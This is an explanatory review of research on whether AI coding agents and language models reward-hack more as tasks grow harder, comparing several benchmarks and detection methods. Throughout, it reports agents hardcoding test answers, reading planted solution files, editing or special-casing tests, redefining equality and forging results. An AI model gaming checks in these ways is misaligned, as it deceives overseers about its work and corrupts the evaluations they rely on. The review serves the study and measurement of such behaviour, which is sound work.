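# Do AI models take shortcuts when a task is too hard for them?

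## What counts as a shortcut, and what is the claim about difficulty?

Developers train and test AI systems against criteria that a computer can measure, such as the share of X-rays a classifier labels correctly or the number of tests a program passes. Each criterion stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the program does its job. A *shortcut* is a way to meet the measured criterion without doing what the task's designer intended, and the *intended solution* is the method the designer had in mind. Researchers have found shortcuts in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models that write software. A common explanation is that a system takes a shortcut when the intended solution is too hard for it.

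Programming offers a clear example. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave hard programming problems to agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files in a loop. Each agent worked in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a list of test cases with their expected outputs, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. An agent that cannot find the right algorithm can still pass all of these tests by hardcoding, which means writing a program that recognises the listed inputs and prints the listed outputs. Such a program fails on almost any other input.

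Hardcoding is also a case of *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the reward, the test or the grader. "Hacking" and "cheating" are looser words for the same thing, and the *exploit* is the flaw or move used, here the readable list of answers. Some programs are harder to classify. One program by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched exhaustively for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for everything larger, on the guess that most large cases have the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues call such programs heuristic solutions and count them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since they may be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. About a fifth of Claude Code's attempts were heuristic solutions and only 2% were hardcoded, so the hack rate would be much higher if heuristic solutions counted as hacks.

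A model can take a shortcut without being an agent or making anything like a decision to cheat. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 on scans from a third, in Indiana. It reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the high joint score came from telling the two hospital systems apart. Ranking the joint set of scans by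 hospital system alone, without using the images, gave 0.861.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from both, helped by metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. Zech and colleagues tested that by resampling the training data, and found that the detector relied more on the hospital when the hospital better predicted the label. With equal pneumonia rates at both sites, the detector scored 0.739 on scans from the two training systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training systems and 0.641 in Indiana.

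*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such cases. It describes a shortcut as a rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails when the data change in ways the intended solution can handle. In its toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the network learns to use the position and ignore the shape. Both rules fit the training data, so the network could not have learned from that data which one the designer wanted.

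Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts the pneumonia detector as a reward hacker too, arguing that any proxy measure invites reward hacking. "Shortcut" seems the better word there, because the detector had no grader to exploit and no alternative course of action. It learned the cue from a lopsided dataset during training, whereas a coding agent can first encounter an exploit in the middle of a task.

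### How language models come by their behaviour

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run the network on a very large body of text, including computer code, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The pretrained model can continue a half-written program or an answer key, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

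Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check. Developers mix these methods in different proportions, so two models with the same pretraining can behave quite differently.

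Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, or sometimes another model, to check each answer automatically and reward those that pass. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The method is only as good as the checker. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) describe a model that has to judge whether a piece of code is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the code fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer "correct", but no test can confirm this because code that passes may still have a bug. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it can therefore earn a reward by bluffing on any buggy program the tests miss.

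### The gap hypothesis and its rivals

The claim about difficulty requires a measure of how hard a task is for a particular model. The main measure is the *honest success rate*, *p*, which is the share of attempts by the intended route that succeed. In the code-judging example, Bottman and Oblomkov define it as the share of the model's proposed counterexamples that the checker accepts. *The gap* is how far a task's difficulty exceeds what the model can do by the intended route, so a low *p* means a large gap.

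Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, states the idea as a "complexity threshold": post-training keeps hacking down as long as the honest solution stays tractable, and beyond that point exploits win out. Stated loosely, the hypothesis runs together three predictions that can come apart:

1. For one model, the hack rate rises as *p* falls.
2. On a fixed set of tasks, stronger models hack less.
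3. Different models hack at the same rate when their *p* is the same.

If the third prediction holds and the hack rate falls as *p* rises, the second prediction follows, because a stronger model has a higher *p* on the same tasks. The first prediction alone does not imply the second. Suppose a weak model hacks in 2% of attempts when its *p* is 90% and in 10% when its *p* is 30%, while a strong model hacks in 15% and 40% at the same values of *p*. Both models fit the first prediction. But on a task where the weak model's *p* is 30% and the strong model's is 90%, the weak model hacks in 10% of attempts and the strong model in 15%, so the second and third predictions both fail.

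The second prediction can also come true for an unrelated reason, such as a developer training its newer models not to cheat. A fixed set of tasks also gets easier for each new generation of models. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling hack rate on such a set may mean only that the hacking now happens on harder tasks.

One rival explanation is *access*, meaning that a model can use only the exploits it finds. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games that hide a solution file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions give the file's location, while at the hardest, the file is encrypted and placed among decoys, with the key in another directory. If the main limit on hacking is finding the exploit, stronger models should hack more, contrary to the second prediction. Access can also produce the pattern in the first prediction,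 because a hard task keeps an agent working longer, and an agent that opens more files has more chances to find the answer by accident.

The other rival explanation is *disposition*, a model's readiness after training to use an exploit at a given gap. Thaman compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share architecture and pretraining but not post-training, and the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning hacked far more often on the same tasks. Disposition does not affect the first prediction but bears directly on the third. Both rivals are compatible with the gap hypothesis, because a hack requires an available exploit and a readiness to use it, regardless of what difficulty adds. The dispute is over how much of the variation each explains.

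### Four ways of catching a hack

A **honeypot** is an exploit that the experimenter plants so that its use can be detected with certainty. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder named "admin", containing the reference solution and the grading tests, to each of 89 tasks that agents solve at the command line. File watchers log every read or write. They call the method sound but not complete. Every logged access is real, but an agent that cheats without using the planted exploit is counted as honest, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the true rate of hacking.

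An alarm is also weak evidence of motive. The notice in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning in the prompt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, found the full solution in them, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. The watchers score this the same as copying the solution and not disclosing it. Roth and colleagues concede that in their text games an agent may open files out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a planted bug by accident. They add that the method requires a base task with no bugs of its own.

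**Impossible tasks.** In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) change the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the instructions, instead of planting files. One version changes a single expected value, say from 2 to 3. Another keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different output for the same input. The agent is told to follow the written specification, so any pass implies a shortcut. For their realistic multi-file tasks, Zhong et al. confirmed that both the known correct solution and an empty one fail the altered tests, and discarded the few alterations that failed this check.

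This gives a clean count of successful hacks but misses those that fail. It also fixes *p* at zero, so it cannot show how hacking changes as tasks get harder. A conflict between tests and instructions measures obedience as well as honesty. GPT-5's hacking rate on one set ranged from 92% to 1% depending on how strictly the prompt was worded.

**Held-out tests.** The experimenter withholds some test cases and flags as a possible shortcut any program that passes the visible cases but fails the withheld ones. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem, and checked the results by hand. Some flagged programs were genuine attempts that were too slow for the largest case or missed an unusual input. Some heuristic solutions passed everything because the withheld cases resembled the visible ones. Further tests also can't distinguish a correct answer copied from the web from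 the agent's own work. The false alarms are a particular problem for studying difficulty, because genuine attempts are most likely to be nearly right on hard problems.

**Judges.** A person or a language model can read what the agent did and recognise hacks that nobody planned for. Gabor and colleagues found that judges shown only the problem and the final program were highly effective in clear cases. Complex work is harder to judge. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for known cheats, the models caught 86–89% on short algorithmic problems but 42–65% on the multi-file tasks. A judge that misses more hacks on complex tasks will understate a real rise in hacking with difficulty, and may hide it. Judges also can't rely on models to explain why they hacked, since Thaman found no stated rationale in 28% of the hacks by models that show their reasoning.

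These methods measure different things, so their results differ by more than noise. Roth and colleagues ran four recent models through their honeypots, the impossible tasks and the *EVILGENIE* problems. The models hacked 78–100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of the *EVILGENIE* ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked most often of the four on the honeypots and least often on the impossible tasks. A comparison between models therefore holds only for the method that produced it, and comparing one model's honeypot rate with another's rate on impossible tasks is meaningless.

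### Stand-ins for difficulty

The honest success rate is the most direct measure of the gap, but it is hard to obtain when the model is free to cheat. Roth and colleagues compute a hack-free win rate, the share of games won among those without a hack. If a model hacks mainly in games it would have lost, the remaining games are the easier ones, and the rate overstates how often the model would win honestly. A cleaner method is to remove the exploit and run the tasks again, but the experimenter must know where all the exploits are.

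A task with a *p* of zero may be flawed rather than hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes judges that examine groups of attempts that all failed, to decide whether the task is truly hard or whether the instructions are incomplete, the environment is broken or the grader is wrong. *EVILGENIE* includes a problem that countless pairs of numbers would solve, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. Such a task looks extremely hard when difficulty is measured by *p*, and an agent can hardly pass it except by hardcoding the answer. A few of these among the difficult tasks will therefore produce a rise in hacking that is unrelated to ability.

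Other measures of difficulty count effort. Thaman counts tool calls, the separate commands an agent issues, and reports a median of 12 for successful honest runs on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. These medians exclude failed runs, so they probably understate the difference. Roth and colleagues sort their command-line tasks by the average time models took, but hacking can shorten or lengthen that time. Human time, which is how long a skilled person needs for the task, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model. For the same reason, it cannot show by itself how hard a task is for a particular model, since a four-hour task may be trivial for one model and impossible for another.

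### Hacks per attempt and hacks per pass

The term "cheating rate" is used for two different fractions, and one can rise while the other falls. The *hack rate* is the share of all attempts that contain a reward hack, and the *hack share of passes* is the share of passing attempts that passed by using a hack.

Take a model that hacks in 5% of its attempts whatever the difficulty, and always passes when it does. It makes the other 95% honestly and succeeds in a fraction *p* of those. The hack share of passes is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*p*). Over 10,000 attempts:

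| Honest success rate *p* | Honest passes | Hacked passes | Hack rate | Hack share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,600 | 500 | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 500 | 5% | 21% |
| 5% | 475 | 500 | 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 500 | 5% | 84% |

The model behaves the same way in every row. Because the honest passes disappear while the hacks remain, a report that gave only the last column would seem to confirm the first prediction of the gap hypothesis.

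Published figures use both denominators, sometimes in the same report. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post for the coding company Cursor, Jain had a language model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix real software bugs, without telling it which attempts had passed. The headline figure is a share of passes, with 63% of successful fixes looked up rather than worked out. The breakdown by method is a share of all attempts, with 57% copying the fix from the public web and 9% retrieving it from the project's stored history. The two denominators give similar numbers here because Opus passed 87% of the tasks. On tasks it passed 5% of the time, the same 63% could mean that about 3% of all attempts were hacks.

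The measured rate of hacking also depends on what counts as one attempt. In their ranking of models, Roth and colleagues count a run of three consecutive games as hacked if any game contains a hack. A model with an independent 5% chance of hacking each game would therefore have a rate of about 14%.

The hack share of passes is the right figure for judging how far to trust a benchmark score or what kind of answer training is rewarding. The three predictions are about behaviour, so testing them requires the hack rate.

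## Do models cheat more when a task is made harder?

The gap hypothesis's first prediction is that a single model will hack more often as its honest success rate falls. An experiment can test this by making the honest route harder while leaving the exploit as easy to find and use as before. Comparisons between an easy benchmark and a hard one rarely meet this condition, because the tools and exploits differ along with the problems. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer, one using word games and puzzles and the other using data-processing and programming work.

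### Three games at five levels

Roth and colleagues raised the difficulty of three of their text games one step at a time. In Wordle, the player looks for a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. They cut the number of guesses from six to two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They increased the stack from three disks to seven, which lengthens the shortest solution from 7 moves to 127. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles back into order. They increased the number of random moves used to scramble the board from 5 to 50.

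Agents could cheat in the same two ways at every level. They could read the solution in a file elsewhere in their folders, or they could use a bug planted in the game's source code, which they could also read. If a guess was too short, Wordle filled the missing places with letters from the secret word. Hanoi accepted a large disk on a small one, and the 15-puzzle let the player swap any two neighbouring tiles. The software logged a hack whenever an agent read the solution file or used the bug, whether or not it won.

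The five models tested were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each played ten games at every difficulty level of every puzzle, for a total of 750 games. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with each step in difficulty. In one transcript of a Wordle game limited to two guesses, the model noted the limit, found the padding bug in the source code and planned to use it. It then looked through the folders, found a file with the answer and opened that instead.

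Each setting has only ten games. If a model hacks in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 19% to 81%, so one model's curve for one type of game could easily slope the wrong way by chance. The agreement between the curves is stronger evidence, because pooling all models and types of game gives 150 games at each difficulty level.

### Thirteen models on standard and hard work

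Thaman tested 13 models on four families of tasks: processing event data and fitting a model to it, tracing a fault through service logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, each with a standard and a hard variant. The hard variants have 2 to 10 times as much data, more decoy files, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional hidden checks. Both variants have the same outward form and the same available exploits.

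Thaman planted no exploits, but laid out the workspace as public coding benchmarks commonly do, with grading scripts and metadata where the agent can read them. In one log task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two: it listed the folder, found an index file that held the answers and copied them across. Fixed rules label each run from its logs, flagging reads of grading metadata, edits to scoring code, forged intermediate results and similar acts. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks. The agents had no network access and 15 minutes per task, and their prompt did not mention monitoring or honesty.

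All 13 models hacked more on the hard variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, GPT-4o's from 0.9% to 4.1% and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. The difference pooled over models is significant (p < 0.0001, Fisher's exact test), and 13 independent models would all move in the same direction by chance less than once in a thousand times. The individual increases are not significant for models that start near zero.

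Thaman gave each model ten instances per family. For the statistics, Thaman counts each step and each chain of steps as one observation, for a total of 240 steps and 35 chains per model. The reported confidence intervals are about as wide as expected from 275 observations. Thaman does not state how many observations the hard variants had. If they also had 275, Sonnet 4.5's 1.8% would be five hacks, and comparing five hacks with none gives a p-value of about 0.06.

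Some of the reported rates are too low for this sample size. GPT-4o's 0.5% on the data-pipeline family would require more than 180 observations, but ten instances of six steps give only 60. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

The 13 models also faced the same tasks, so their results are less independent than the sign test assumes. If a few hard variants happened to contain an easier exploit, all 13 rates would rise together. The decoy files are one possible cause, since the hard variants add more of them. Thaman's own rules for a secure environment list decoys among the evaluation-related material to keep away from agents.

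With only two difficulty levels, we can't tell whether cheating jumps at a complexity threshold, as Thaman proposes, or rises steadily with difficulty. The results from the text games, which have five levels, look more like a steady rise, and the models that cheated frequently in Thaman's tests already had cheating rates well above zero on the standard tasks.

### Are harder tasks simply longer?

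Under the access explanation, an agent that works longer on a hard task comes across more exploits, so it would hack in a larger share of its attempts even if its readiness to cheat never changed.

In Thaman's data, the median honest run took 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. If each call carried the same risk of a hack at both levels, a model with a hack rate of *h* on standard tasks would have a rate of roughly 1 − (1 − *h*)^(23/12) on hard ones. The last column below gives this estimate for each model.

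| Model | Standard | Hard | Hard, expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
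| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |

For the seven models that hack often, the rate predicted from length alone is within three percentage points of the observed rate, sometimes above it and sometimes below. By this calculation, length can explain their results without any effect of difficulty. Of the six models that rarely hack, four hacked two to four times as often as length would predict, and the two Claude 4.5 models went from no hacks to a few.

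None of these six is conclusive alone, because their standard rates are so uncertain. Thaman's confidence interval for GPT-4o extends to 2.6%, and length alone would raise a true rate that high to 4.9%. Sonnet 4.5's recorded rate is zero, but its true rate could be 1.3%, which length would raise to 2.5%. Together, the six average 0.5% on standard tasks and 3.0% on hard ones, where length predicts 0.9%. If the hard variants had a sample similar to the standard ones, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

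The calculation is crude because the medians pool all the models and leave out failed runs. The assumption of a constant risk of hacking per call is also doubtful. In the log task, o3 took the answer in its first two calls, and a hack that happens when an agent first looks around is no more likely in a long task than in a short one. To the extent that hacks happen this early, the formula overstates the effect of task length, and difficulty may also matter for the models that hack often.

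Wordle separates difficulty from length better, because its harder games allow fewer guesses. Commands that read files do not count as guesses, so an agent can still search the folders for any length of time, but the task doesn't force it to stay longer. Roth and colleagues report the rise in hacking for most models and games without singling out Wordle, though they illustrate it with a single example of one model's reasoning in a six-guess and a two-guess game.

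*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a signal inside the models for a task going badly. The signal grew with the number of failed attempts mentioned in the prompt, but not with the number of seconds the tests had taken to run, which also suggests that elapsed time does not explain the cheating.

Thaman also varied length directly, by linking steps into chains where each step needs the previous step's output. A program recomputes the intermediate results, so it rejects forged ones even if they have the right format. The hack rate is low for chains of one or two steps, rises moderately up to four, jumps at five, and then levels off or dips slightly. If each additional step only added another chance to cheat, the rate should rise more evenly and keep rising.

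Thaman argues that the jump occurs because step 5 is the first step the agent cannot check for itself. In the first four steps, it can count rows, compare formats and see whether its output makes sense. At step 5, the grader tests the agent's model on hidden data in the data-processing family, and its repair script on unseen cases in the log family. Of the other two families, one sets a memory limit that only the grader measures, and the other tests the agent's work on unseen kinds of data corruption. An honest agent therefore has to submit its work without knowing whether it will pass.

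The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Each of the 13 models ran five chains at each length, or 65 chains per length, so the mean hack rate of 8.1% at length five is about five hacked chains. Thaman also built chains from a set of small calibration tasks, such as checking dates or comparing version numbers. These have no hidden-data step, yet hacking rises with their length too, reaching 2.3% at length five. Running steps 5 and 6 on their own and comparing them with steps 1 to 4 would separate the effect of uncheckable work from the effect of a long chain.

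### Measures that rise with difficulty by construction

Other studies report much steeper increases, but some of them measure hacking in a way that depends on whether the honest solution failed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a clear example, studies models trained by reinforcement learning on problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. The models hack by writing or altering the function that is supposed to test their solution. After training, each model answered 353 new problems 16 times. The experimenters sorted the problems into thirds by the model's solve rate before training, which is close to a direct measure of *p*.

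In one group of these models, "strict" hacks, in which the model tampers with the test function and also gets the solution wrong, were about 30 percentage points more common on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest (95% interval 26 to 34). This rise came almost entirely from the models failing to solve hard problems more often. They tampered in 90% to 99% of answers at every level of difficulty, but on easy problems they usually also solved the problem, so those answers didn't count as strict hacks. Since these models tampered so often even on easy problems, they had little room to tamper more on hard ones. The result therefore does not show that difficulty is irrelevant for models that hack less.

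The two main experiments, one by Thaman and one by Roth and colleagues, avoid this problem because both record an exploit whether or not the agent also solved the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, from a parser whose reference version has about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. The paper measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests. The gap that marks the start of the worst tenth of runs rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

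Some of those runs were plainly hacks, including one in which the agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an agent that builds all the features in good faith and fails to make them work together gets the same kind of score. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing number of connections between features, which would widen the difference in a large program even if no agent took a shortcut.

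*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models took shortcuts on mathematics and science questions for which benchmarks mark only the final answer. It counted a solution as a shortcut if it reached the right answer by guessing, numerical search or checking a remembered candidate when the question called for a derivation. The rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The true rates are probably higher, because the model that judged the solutions found only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. The three sets contain different problems and were not all tested on the same models, so difficulty is only one of several differences between them. For example, the harder benchmarks may have more questions with short, easily checked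 answers, which are especially open to guessing.

In a follow-up test on hard mathematics problems, Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined 27.3% of the questions. The share of questions with both a correct answer and a proper derivation also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. If the models had been guessing answers they could have derived, that share should have risen once they were told to avoid shortcuts. The models seem to have taken most of the shortcuts on problems where they could not produce a derivation, as the gap hypothesis predicts.

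### Making the exploit harder

A model that weighs solving a task against cheating should also respond to changes in how hard it is to cheat. Roth and colleagues tested this in Wordle, with the solution file as the only exploit. They ran each of the five models 30 times at each of six levels of concealment. From the second level on, the prompt no longer gives the file's location, so the model has to list its home folder and pick the file out from others. At later levels, the file is one and then two folders down, with more decoys, and at the last level it is encrypted.

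Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less as the file became harder to reach. Qwen and Kimi read it in every run at the first level, where the prompt gave its location, and in none at any other level. Going from the first level to the second takes very little effort, just one short command. These two models' behavior changed with whether the file came to their attention, which fits the access explanation better than any weighing of effort. A prompt that names a file may also look like an invitation to open it, so the fact that they always read it at the first level is weak evidence of cheating.

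Thaman made the exploits in the Reward Hacking Benchmark harder with four defences. The first removes metadata and other material the agent does not need. The second changes file names or adds a code that has to pass through every intermediate result. The third moves the grader out of reach and protects its files, and the fourth checks that the agent carried out each step. Each defence alone cut the hack rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%, and all four together cut it to 0.8%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, presumably because it also includes hard variants or chains.

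The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. If agents had mostly used the hacks to pass tasks they could not do, blocking the hacks should have lowered the rate by up to 5.7 points. In the log task, o3 solved the problem honestly once the metadata folder was gone. Some hacks may never have earned credit, such as forged results that failed the grader's recomputation, and blocking those would not lower the success rate either. Even so, the result suggests that many agents used exploits on tasks they could have done without them.

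These agents behaved differently from the models that Ren and colleagues told to stop guessing, which mostly had no proper derivation to use instead. Both results make sense if hacking depends on how much harder the honest route is than the exploit, whether because it will probably fail or because it takes many steps. A model may copy an answer to save six tool calls even when its *p* is high, or work honestly despite a low *p* because it never finds the file.

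This changes the gap hypothesis somewhat, because the honest success rate measures the chance of failure but not the amount of work. Most of the experiments increase both together. Thaman's hard variants, for example, have more data to process and tighter limits. The text games come closer to separating the two. Moving seven disks takes many steps but follows a simple known procedure, while Wordle with two guesses is short and mainly a matter of luck. Separate results for games like these, with more than ten runs per setting, would help show which kind of difficulty leads to more hacking.

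### When no honest gain is possible

If inability alone made models cheat, they should cheat most on tasks that can't be solved honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes such a task. Seven agents received tables of data and were asked to write a program that predicts the last column and to improve its score on a public test set. A separate test set, which the agents never saw, showed whether any improvement was real. Two of the three task types contain a real pattern as well as a planted shortcut. In the third, the column to predict is a series of coin flips, so no honest program can do better than 50%.

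Hacking was least common on the coin flips, where judges found it in 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two task types. But the exploits differ. In the type with the 82.5% rate, several rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and the agent can average that source's earlier values. In the other, it can copy the value of a nearly identical row. Both look much like ordinary data analysis. To beat 50% on the coin flips, an agent has to use test labels that the instructions forbid it to use, or keep adjusting its program until it gets a lucky score. The judges also didn't count an agent that looked at the labels while experimenting if its final program didn't use them. The low rate therefore shows that a model doesn't necessarily cheat just because it can't improve its score honestly, but we can't tell from it how the same agents would have behaved with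 an easier exploit.

Prasad and colleagues also varied the size of the tables. Across all three task types, the hack rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. They suggest that the real pattern is easier to find in more data, which would fit the gap hypothesis. With 100 rows, the agent has only 80 examples to learn the effect of 50 variables. The task type with repeated sources did not follow this trend, and they suggest that the shortcut there remained the easiest way to get a high score.

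Table size also affects how well the exploit works. A fifth of the rows go into the public test set, so the coin-flip task has 20 test labels in its smallest version and 20,000 in its largest. A random guesser's score typically varies by about 11 percentage points with 20 labels and by about a third of a point with 20,000. Trying one program after another until the score looks good therefore works well on the small table and hardly at all on the large one. Part of the fall in hacking may come from the exploit becoming less effective rather than from the task becoming easier to solve honestly.

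Before settling on these tasks, Prasad and colleagues tried to provoke cheating in autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent repeatedly adjusts the training of a small language model. They cut the computing budget for each experiment and set performance targets that the agent could not reach. They did only a few runs, and none produced clear cheating. Autoresearch gives the agent strict instructions and makes it log every experiment, which may have discouraged cheating. Prasad and colleagues also point out that the task is so open-ended that the agent always has another legitimate setting to adjust, however far it is from the target.

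## What do models do when honest attempts keep failing?

The hardest tasks are those that no honest attempt can pass. Zhong and colleagues built *ImpossibleBench* for this case from 103 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the SWE-bench tasks, an agent fixes a reported bug in a real open-source project. Each task has a "one-off" version, with one expected value in the tests changed, and a "conflicting" version, with an added test that contradicts an existing one. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes.

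On the bug-fixing tasks, agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, learning after each attempt which tests had failed. The prompt told them not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks, which was possible only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. Models cheated far less on the contest problems. GPT-5 passed three of the one-off versions (2.9%), but it had no tools there and so could not edit the test file.

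Models with higher scores on the original tasks generally cheated more. The Claude models were an exception, since Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues saw less of this improvement among OpenAI's models.

### What a hack rate at *p* = 0 measures

Passing an impossible task takes skill as well as willingness to cheat. Unless the agent disables the whole test file, it has to satisfy the other tests, which usually means fixing the real bug, and then get around the contradictory test. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier bug-fixing tasks. They suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated codebase even if it is going to cheat. This finding doesn't contradict the gap hypothesis, though it seems to, because the honest success rate is zero on all of these tasks and only the difficulty of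 hacking varies. Stronger models may pass more of them partly because they are better at hacking.

On the conflicting tasks, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special cases, counted how often a function had been called, or redefined what "equal" means. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases. A simple special case cannot return two different results for the same input, which probably explains why GPT-5's cheating rate was 22 percentage points lower on the conflicting tasks than on the one-off tasks, while Opus 4.1's was only 4 points lower.

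Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests to pass them, which helped most with Opus 4.1. It did not stop agents from special-casing the tests or redefining comparisons.

Strict prompts nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting contest problems but had less effect on o3. o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with instructions only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, and 33% of the time with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. On the bug-fixing tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

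Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that asks for human help. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the effect on Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Part of the drop occurred simply because an agent that has ended its run cannot cheat later.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 Python exercises so easy that skill hardly matters, such as converting a Roman numeral. Each exercise has four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. For example, one exercise asks for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus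 and Kimi K3 in 69%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 100%.

The third prediction of the gap hypothesis, that models with the same *p* hack at the same rate, therefore fails at *p* = 0. Older models also differed in *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure*, where GPT-5-mini hacked consistently once a task became impossible and Llama 4 Maverick rarely did. The tendency to hack may extend beyond code. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agentic tasks also make up more plausible-sounding answers to impossible questions, which it calls weak evidence of a general tendency.

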